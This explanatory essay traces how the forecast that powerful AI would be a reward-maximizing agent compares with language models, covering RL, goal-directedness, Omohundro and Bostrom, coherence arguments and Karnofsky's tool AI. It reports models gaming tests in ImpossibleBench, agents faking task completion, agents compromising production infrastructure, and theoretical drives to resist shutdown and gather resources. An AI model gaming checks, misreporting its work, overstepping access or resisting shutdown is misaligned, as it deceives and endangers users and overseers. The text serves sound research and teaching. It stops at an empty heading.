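# The expectation that powerful AI would be a reward-maximizing agent, and what language models did to it

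## Reward-maximizing agents, language models and two ways of forecasting AI behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error to take actions that earn more of a numerical reward. For years it supplied a common picture of powerful and dangerous artificial intelligence: a system with an explicit objective that picks whichever actions best achieve it. But the first AI systems with broad abilities were language models, neural networks that engineers had trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and at first they showed little sign of pursuing anything. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observed that discussion of AI safety had mostly assumed a "delegate agent", which acts in the world on a person's behalf, and had paid comparatively little attention to systems that only produce text. Researchers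 still disagree about how wrong the older picture was, partly because "agent", "reward" and "goal" each have a technical sense and a looser everyday one.

### The objective of an RL agent

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is whatever learns and makes the decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on RL, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot is in one of two states, high battery or low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to the charger. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. It gets one point for each can, minus three if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue it, and otherwise zero. The robot's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as searching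 when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. The robot learns by changing its policy based on the rewards it receives.

To compare policies, RL needs a measure of how good a whole stream of rewards is. The usual one is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the present action, R₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent must choose between a reward of 5 today and a reward of 10 three steps later. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 today, so an agent that maximizes G passes up the 5. If the 10 were seven steps away, it would be worth only 4.78 today, and the agent would take the 5. "Expected" means that uncertain rewards are weighted by their probability. If the reward three steps away arrived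 only half the time, it would be worth about 3.6 today, and the agent would again take the 5.

Sutton and Barto attach a philosophical claim to this formula, which they call the reward hypothesis. They propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of one such number. This leads easily to the idea that intelligence is skill at achieving goals, which is how one formal definition treats it. In the same chapter, they warn that a designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, as a stand-in for winning, may end up with a program that captures pieces but loses the game.

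### Predicting the next word

A language model instead predicts the next word in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to each possible next word: 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one word from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The same procedure can answer questions with almost nothing added. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next word is "Charles", followed by "Darwin".

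A language model is trained on existing text. At each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and its penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). If that probability was 0.6, the loss is about 0.51 (using natural logarithms); if it was 0.08, the loss is about 2.5, and if it was 1, the loss is zero. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

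This loss does not reward the model for affecting the world. The next word was on the page before the model made its prediction, so no prediction can change it. The can-collecting robot, by contrast, changes its own situation with every action, and its later rewards depend on those changes. A pure predictor may still contain something like a goal. People with goals wrote the text, and predicting what a chess player or a swindler will write next may require some internal model of what that person wants. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, leave this possibility open for networks trained by prediction alone. But any goals that do appear there come from the text, since the objective contains none.

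### How developers make a present-day assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word and acquires most of what it knows. According to a Georgia Tech lecture, this stage gives the model broad world knowledge, command of language and some ability to reason, but afterwards it still does not reliably follow instructions, is not consistently helpful and does not refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore usually continue with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good responses. Zhang's *Introduction to Foundation Model Posttraining* places this step between pretraining and the first use of RL.

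In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. RL then trains the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. This is short-horizon RL because each reward is for a single short output.

Finally, developers apply RL to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists this stage after RLHF and links it to better reasoning in models like OpenAI's o1. Some of these tasks take many steps, and training on them is called long-horizon RL. For example, a model that repairs a fault in a large codebase has to read files, run commands and try things that fail, and the reward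 depends on how the whole sequence turns out.

The terms used for the robot also apply to language models. The state is the text so far, including the output of any commands, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model itself. A current assistant got most of its knowledge and habits from learning to predict text, but it also went through later stages of training, including RL, so "just predicts text" and "RL agent" are both incomplete descriptions of it.

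### Training with reward, pursuing reward, pursuing something else

OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* notes that people in the field often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, and so say things like "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This is harmless as shorthand, but as a description of a finished system it makes a substantial extra claim. The training procedure does the maximizing, by searching for a policy with a high expected return, and it produces a network with certain dispositions. Those dispositions earned reward during training, but that does not settle what the network will do in a situation where they stop earning it.

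In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a toy environment where it earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. At test time there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently went on gathering far more keys than it could use. Its developers had trained it with reward, but it was pursuing keys rather than reward, which came only from boxes. No observer could have seen this while boxes were plentiful, because an agent pursuing reward would have behaved the same way.

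A reward maximizer is a system whose behaviour is best predicted by assuming that it picks whatever brings it the most reward. Such a system would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough, and if it had discovered a way to raise its score without opening boxes, it would have used it. Few observations show that a system is a reward maximizer. In another case that Ngo and colleagues cite, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that the claw only appeared to grasp it, and the human judges rewarded this. This is called reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the policy was pursuing reward, because a policy that had merely learned the rewarded movement would do the same. Telling the two apart requires changing the circumstances, for example by giving the judges a second camera. Some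 forecasters go further and argue that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal.

Ngo and colleagues define what it takes to have a goal in terms of what happens inside the network. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents both outcomes it could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured outcomes. They regard it as an open question how far existing policies do this.

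### Goal-directed and weakly goal-directed

Judging from behaviour alone, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it steers towards an outcome across changing circumstances and finds new means when the old ones fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned a related idea into a number. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they compute it as

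(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the system's own abilities allow − random performance).

One of their tasks was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly wrong readings, so a careful builder measures each block several times. If random stacking gives 15 cm on average, full use of a model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16 cm, the score is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does the best it can, because the formula is meant to separate lack of effort from lack of ability.

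Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, although the same model measured more carefully when that was the whole job. These models are now old, and the researchers could not systematically test "thinking" models, which often made up the environment's replies.

The score concerns a goal that the experimenter supplies and doesn't measure whether the model has any goal between experiments. A weakly goal-directed system can act towards a goal when prompted but has no stable goal that persists from one prompt to the next. Suppose a model, on request, measures the blocks, compares them and builds the tallest tower it can. If a user opens a new conversation and asks for the lowest tower, and the model builds that just as readily, with no leftover preference for height,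 it is weakly goal-directed. It might score close to 1 on both tasks, because "weakly" refers to how long the goal lasts, not how hard the model works at it. Everitt and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found that language models in dialogue did not aim to accomplish any goal of their own.

### Forecasting from goals and forecasting from data

Suppose a company gives a coding model a specification and a set of tests, but one test mistakenly requires a wrong answer, so no correct program can pass them all. What will the model do?

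A goal-based forecast starts by asking what the system's goal is, what it knows and which available action would serve that goal best. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues explain that the objective need not correspond to anything identifiable inside the machine, as long as treating the system as an optimizer of that objective predicts its behaviour well. If the coding model's goal is to pass the tests, it will edit the faulty test. If something blocks that route, it will look for another, and a more capable model will find more of them. If its goal is to give the user a correct program, it will report the problem. The method gives definite predictions once the goal is known, but the goal is hard to identify, and the key-collecting agent shows how easily an observer can get it wrong.

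A data-based forecaster asks what the situation resembles in the training data and which responses later training strengthened. Programmers have written many complaints about broken tests and many shabby workarounds. Human raters may have preferred reports of success to reports of trouble. RL on coding tasks rewarded passing the tests, so any trick that got past the checker became more likely. This forecaster therefore also expects cheating, especially in settings that look like the training tasks, and expects its rate to vary with the wording of the request. The method is well suited to predicting patterns that serve no purpose. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences in which the professor is "he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. But the method can fail because the training corpus is large enough to contain precedents for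 almost anything, and because RL can produce behaviour that no text contains.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran nearly this experiment. They altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the specification, told the models to put the specification first, and counted every pass as a cheat. When they changed a single expected value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the larger software-repair tasks and 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. On puzzles with flatly contradictory tests, its cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and point out flawed tests. Letting it hand the problem to a human cut its cheating on repair tasks with such tests from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

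A goal-based forecaster can point out that the models found new ways to pass the tests when the obvious one was forbidden. Told not to touch the tests, some models complied but wrote code that recognized the test inputs, or that redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. The data-based forecaster can answer that a settled drive to pass tests would be unlikely to vanish because of a few extra sentences in a prompt. The loose prompts also produced cheating rates above 85% even when they did not mention passing the tests, which looks like a habit from training. Weak goal-directedness fits this evidence best, meaning that the models vigorously pursue an end within a task, but the prompt does much to set that end.

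Other results are harder to explain as the pursuit of a goal. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave agents infeasible tasks and the option of reporting the problem. Agents often invented interface elements, filled in the wrong fields or announced success too early. Clicking an imaginary button serves no goal except appearing to have finished. This behaviour makes more sense as imitation of how a completed task usually looks, particularly since most benchmark tasks are feasible by design, as the same paper notes. But agents can also find workarounds that succeed. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agents with tasks that were impossible under their configuration searched for ways around the obstacle and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a major AI platform.

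Both methods can predict cheating, so the informative tests change one thing and keep the rest fixed. A goal-based forecaster expects the same behaviour when the wording or layout changes but the task stays equally hard. A data-based forecaster expects a misleading cue to pull the system off course even when the cue is irrelevant to the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments along these lines, and the results gave some support to each method. The agent coped with transformations that left the difficulty unchanged, but it was sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. Harder tasks also affected its behaviour, though the reason is less clear, because an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability.

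## Why many expected powerful AI to be a goal-pursuing agent

Four arguments led people to expect that powerful AI would pursue goals. They rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### Intelligence defined as achieving goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to define intelligence in a way that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a computer program. They surveyed some 70 existing definitions, by the count in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

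To turn their definition of intelligence into a number, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give any agent a goal. We can tell people in words what we want, but Legg and Hutter decided that a good command of language was too much to assume of machines. Instead they used the reward signal from reinforcement learning, much as a trainer gives a dog treats, and made collecting reward the agent's goal. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average. A more intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

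The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent π is a policy that can take account of everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, and E is the set of all such rules that a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The definition has no discount rate, because any fixed rate limits how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, rewards more than about 20 steps away hardly count, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that.

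K(μ) measures the complexity of an environment as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description 1/1024, so half marks in the first add 64 times as much to the score as a perfect performance in the second. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

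On this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it is useless outside chess. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, gets the highest score. AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as possible, giving more weight to simpler ones. As observations come in, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted them. It then calculates the total reward from each course of action, averaged over the environments that remain possible according to their weights, and takes the course with the highest average.

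Suppose only two environments fit AIXI's observations so far, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 5-bit description. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing the left button earns a reward of 0.5 in the simpler environment only, and pressing the right button earns 1 in the other environment only. The expected reward is 0.4 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI presses left.

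Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and even if one could, averaging over all possible futures would take far too much computation. Legg and Hutter treated it as a theoretical ideal. But it is a reward maximizer in the strict sense, and it ranks highest because they derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

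*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weighting. The choice of reward, however, matters more to the question of what powerful AI would be like. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that could also include chatbots and prediction algorithms, and any system that takes inputs and gives outputs can have a score. They were not forecasting that intelligent machines would be agents. But they set aside the possibility of an intelligent system with no objective, arguing that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Language models undermine that reasoning because they can be very useful without a lasting objective. The user supplies an objective in words, a method that Legg and Hutter had ruled out as too demanding.

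### Different goals, the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is the harmless one of playing chess, in a short conference talk that he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

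A chess-playing robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. With more energy and computing power it could play more and better, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them from other people. Improving its own software would help it in every later game, but a careless change might also alter its goal, which would ruin its whole future as judged by its current goal. So it has a reason to write its goal down explicitly as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and to protect that function from interference. Omohundro doubted that programmers could stop a capable machine from improving itself. If they locked it out of its own code, it might build another program to do the forbidden computation.

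These conclusions depend on Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Under that definition, he said, it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He also cited the human appetite for self-improvement as evidence, but *AI prediction case study 5* notes that many people have no such appetite and some reject high-powered careers. The argument therefore assumes either that advanced AI would have different motives from these people, or that they too would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

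Omohundro's robot is not usually a reward maximizer. It would be dangerous because of its goals in the world, whether or not anyone had trained it with reward. A robot whose utility function was "make the number in the games-won register as large as possible" could simply edit the register. This is called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a button to stimulate them and refused food. If the utility function instead refers to actual games of chess, editing the register achieves nothing, so the robot has no reason to do it.

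The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their best-known form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. The argument for the orthogonality thesis runs as follows:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill in the service of any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake.
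3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

A superintelligent machine could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, such as an agent that wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. He also argued that high intelligence might not lead a machine to discover moral truths and be moved by them. Even if such truths exist and move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) discusses both moral realism and the messiness of human motives as possible weak points of the theory.

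Orthogonality alone would make a superintelligence hard to predict. The instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability:

1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals, and in a wide range of situations, the same few things raise the chance of success: surviving, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources.
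3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize this.
4. So many intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue these same things.

Modest goals do not obviously avoid the conclusion. An expected utility maximizer that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue if checking has no downside and no other action would add more.

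Together the two theses imply that a machine with a pointless or harmless-sounding goal could have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to remove people who might interfere. Bostrom added that it might behave well only as long as doing so served its goal. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he repeated the argument for a much larger audience and also discussed an AI whose goal is to maximize its own future reward signal. Such an AI could seize the signal and fix it at the maximum, but it would still have a reason to gather resources to protect the signal.

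Both theses apply only to agents that have final goals, and the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible. Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice, though he thought simple goals would probably be easier to build in than human values. He also noted exceptions to instrumental convergence. An agent with reliable expert advisers might not need more intelligence, and one facing equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding.

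He wrote that one could predict what a superintelligence would want from its designers' intentions, from the instrumental reasons above, or from what it inherited from a human template, such as a digital copy of a human brain. Training on an enormous quantity of human writing is another way to pass on human habits. A forecaster who had considered it in 2012 would have had less reason to expect the first capable systems to be as alien as the sand-counter.

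### Preferences that run in a circle

Omohundro and Bostrom both start from an agent that already has a goal. The coherence argument is supposed to explain why a capable system would come to have something like a goal. It begins with circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the usual case, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the example of an agent that prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose it starts with a slice of pineapple and $10, and will pay one cent each time to swap its slice for one it prefers. A trader can sell it onion, then mushroom, then pineapple, which leaves it with its original topping and $9.97. If the trader makes an offer every ten seconds, the agent runs out of money after a thousand trades, in a little under three hours. It ends up with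 a slice of onion, which it could have had for one cent by stopping after the first trade.

No utility function can describe an agent that prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, because it would have to give onion a higher number than itself. If the numbers were 3 for onion, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushroom, an agent that started with mushroom would make at most two trades and then refuse all further offers. Similar arguments apply to uncertainty. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

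Expected utility theory, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, describes an agent without such flaws. It picks the option with the highest expected utility, weighting outcomes by their probability as RL does with rewards. Omohundro expected advanced AI to end up close to this ideal. He argued that competitors in a market punish only the mistakes they have already found, whereas a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of its mistakes in advance. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes a similar argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent".

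Bostrom himself was cautious about this step. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of becoming consistent. The theorems may also prove less than people have claimed. *There are no coherence theorems* collects and disputes such claims, including the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws resources away. Dutch book arguments, for instance, constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

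The best-known objection came in 2018 from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. The pizza agent's behaviour can be explained the same way, since it may have wanted that exact series of a thousand trades. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip.

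The trick is to assign utilities to whole histories rather than to outcomes such as holding a slice of onion. Expected utility theory allows this because it does not restrict what an agent may care about. So even if advanced AI must maximize some utility function, it does not follow that it will gather resources, resist being switched off or pursue anything we would recognize as a goal. In the 2019 essay quoted above, Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct but thought the matter more complicated than Shah had made it seem.

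The most developed reply is Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviours much more likely than others. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits everything a system does, even if the system's actual preferences conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to move once the couple settles the argument.

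In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes but allows only evening use. If the program prefers a better membership and more money, but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, though someone could still argue that it wanted exactly this outcome. A program that can notice the waste has a reason to change itself, its developers have a reason to change it, and customers may switch to a rival that wastes less.

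Grace thinks such corrections will usually lead to recognizable goals. Someone repairing the assistant will probably make it trade money for gym access at a consistent rate, and is very unlikely to make it want one exact sequence of purchases. A system that stops working against itself also becomes more effective at whatever it was already pursuing. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices, and it may not apply at all to a system that has no preferences.

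Her reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend less on the theorems than on the premise that the system, or the process that shaped it, already cares about outcomes. Training that scores the final result would support that premise, since a program that trades in circles ends up with less money and a lower score. Training that scores each predicted word against an existing text supports it much less.

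### The successes of RL from 2013 to 2018

The arguments above relied little on evidence from working systems, but from 2013 researchers also had working agents to point to. That year DeepMind, a London laboratory that Legg had co-founded, announced a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. It outplayed a human expert at three of them. In 2015 DeepMind reported results on 49 games, using the same network design and learning settings for each. The program reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. Legg co-wrote the 2015 paper, and the set-up resembled his definition on a small scale, with one learning method, many environments and a reward from each.

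Go was a harder test because it has far too many possible positions for a program to search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by RL, playing against versions of itself. The following year a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess, shogi and Go. It was given the rules and a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it looked ahead through possible moves before choosing one.

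Many people concluded that the strongest systems would not rely on imitating humans. AlphaZero also closely matched the theorists' picture of powerful AI as a goal-pursuing agent. It had an explicit objective, it planned, and it found moves that surprised experts, so predicting its play meant working out which moves would win.

OpenAI Five, which OpenAI announced in 2018, extended this to Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes and see only part of the map. It played about 180 years' worth of games against itself each day. During training, its designers raised the discount rate from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a reward lost half its weight when it was about five minutes away instead of 46 seconds. Many researchers had expected such long horizons to need new methods, but OpenAI used a standard algorithm and a very large amount of computing power. The system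 lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the reigning world champions the following April.

The laboratories were open about pursuing AI through RL. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, told a research conference in 2016 that AI equals RL plus deep learning, with RL supplying the objective and deep learning the mechanism. OpenAI's technical goals, published the same year, included a household robot, an agent that could understand language, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. Its first major releases were tools for RL. Gym, released in April 2016, gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing RL algorithms. Universe, released that December, let an agent use more than a thousand games, websites and other programs as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI presented it as a way to measure and train general intelligence.

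Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had worked on the part of Universe that dealt with web pages. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the field's years of RL on games a misstep, including early OpenAI's work. He said he had doubted at the time that games would lead to general intelligence. He also thought his own project had come far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If filling in a web form took ten correct actions in a row, and a random action were correct one time in a hundred, the agent would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Karpathy's remedy was to train a language model first, because it would already have learned roughly what forms are and what people do with them, and then to teach it to use a computer.

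The limits of these results are easier to see in hindsight, but some of the evidence was available earlier. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program scored essentially nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. Games also offer a clear score and unlimited practice, which most human work does not. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each Atari game and a separate AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go, so none of the finished systems had broad abilities. The results showed that RL could produce formidable goal-pursuing agents where someone could define and simulate the task, but they gave weaker support to the idea that RL alone would produce a generally capable one.

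### Which arguments need RL

Only the argument from these successes depends on RL being the way to build AI. If broadly capable systems are built another way, that argument becomes a much weaker forecast of what the first ones would be like. Legg and Hutter used the formalism of RL only to score agents, and their measure applies to a system however its developers built it.

The coherence argument was originally independent of RL, but it became less so after Shah's objection, because it now has to assume some pressure towards good outcomes. Long-horizon RL is an obvious source of that pressure, though competition between products or a developer's dislike of waste could also provide it.

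Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's instrumental convergence, if they hold at all, hold for any sufficiently capable planner with a final goal about the future, whether that goal came from RL, programmers or a human template. But a system can produce excellent plans for whatever someone asks without having a final goal of its own. Omohundro excluded these systems when he defined intelligent systems as goal-seeking, and Bostrom's thesis applies only to agents that have final goals. Extending their conclusions to such a system requires a further reason to think that it would acquire a goal, or that people would give it one because an agent is more useful to them than a tool.

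## Who expected something else before 2019

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the institute, a small charity whose researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped to make a future superintelligence "Friendly". Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would have a utility function and act to maximize it. He thought Omohundro's paper on AI drives made the same assumption.

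### Tool AI

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

For Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differed in one instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can always write the tool version if they can separate the calculation from the execution, and Karnofsky believed they could do so for nearly all existing software. He concluded that tools should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

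He answered objections by arguing that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and become a better tool, and that if it needed more data, it could recommend collecting them. He accepted that someone might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but doubted that someone in such a hurry would apply a theory of Friendliness, so he thought the remedy was security against reckless builders.

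Yudkowsky replied within a few months. He didn't rule out building a planner that only makes suggestions, but he denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. He mainly criticized the seemingly harmless step of explaining the plan to the user. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of positions, so a program that advises on harder matters needs some criterion for selecting what to tell people. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost, as the program predicted. If the programmers instead score answers by how good the outcome is, the program may tell the patient something false that leads to a good outcome.

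Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the default, pointing out that cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. He listed prominent people who had thought about AI, from Marvin Minsky to Isaac Asimov, and noted that none had considered an advisory planner the obvious solution. He meant this as a defence against the charge that the idea had been neglected, but it also suggests how unusual Karnofsky's picture was at the time. *Tools want to become agents* raises a further objection: a tool looking for the most effective plan might conclude that its owner should put it in charge, because the tool is itself an exceptionally capable resource.

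The first widely used chatbots fit Karnofsky's picture in that they returned text, left users to decide what to do with it and had no evident quantity to maximize. He was wrong to expect that users could inspect a tool's reasoning as a list of options and scores. A language model assigns probabilities to words rather than to plans, and its users can't read its reasons off those probabilities. He also didn't foresee that one system could both draft a contract and debug a program, or that it would learn these skills from text.

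### Why a tool might lose to an agent

Gwern, an independent writer on AI and statistics, wrote the most detailed reply to Karnofsky four years later. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since expanded), he gave one argument from economics and another from learning.

The economic argument is that a business that has a person approve each of a program's suggestions will tend to lose to one that doesn't. If approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double its speed. The person's judgement also becomes less useful as the program improves. In "advanced chess", where players may consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they picked among the machine's suggestions, and from about 2007 victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern also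 thought that customers mostly want results rather than advice, for example to arrive somewhere without having to drive.

The argument from learning is less obvious:

1. Some data teach a program much more than others, and some problems deserve more computation than others.
2. Choosing what to look at, how long to compute, which experiment to run and how to adjust one's own design are all actions.
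3. A program that learns to make these choices well will learn faster, and end up more capable, than one that has to take its data and its computation as given.
4. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps.
5. So people who want only good answers will still have a reason to build an agent.

A program that has to find an alloy's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range needs about a thousand measurements if the temperatures are random. If it can choose each temperature, it needs only ten, because it can test the middle of the range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. Gwern's larger example was AlphaGo, which played against itself and reached positions that no person had recorded.

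Step 4 compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but it doesn't show which is easier to build first. Gwern wrote that a tool could not bootstrap itself, because it only makes its best guess from a static set of data. But models trained on static data gained much broader abilities than any self-playing program had, because people had already done the exploring and written down what they found. Gwern also called RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers followed roughly that division when they trained models on text first and applied RL afterwards.

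He had also suggested that a tool might contain planning processes of its own. He later added that this had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent after training only to predict text.

### Oracle AI

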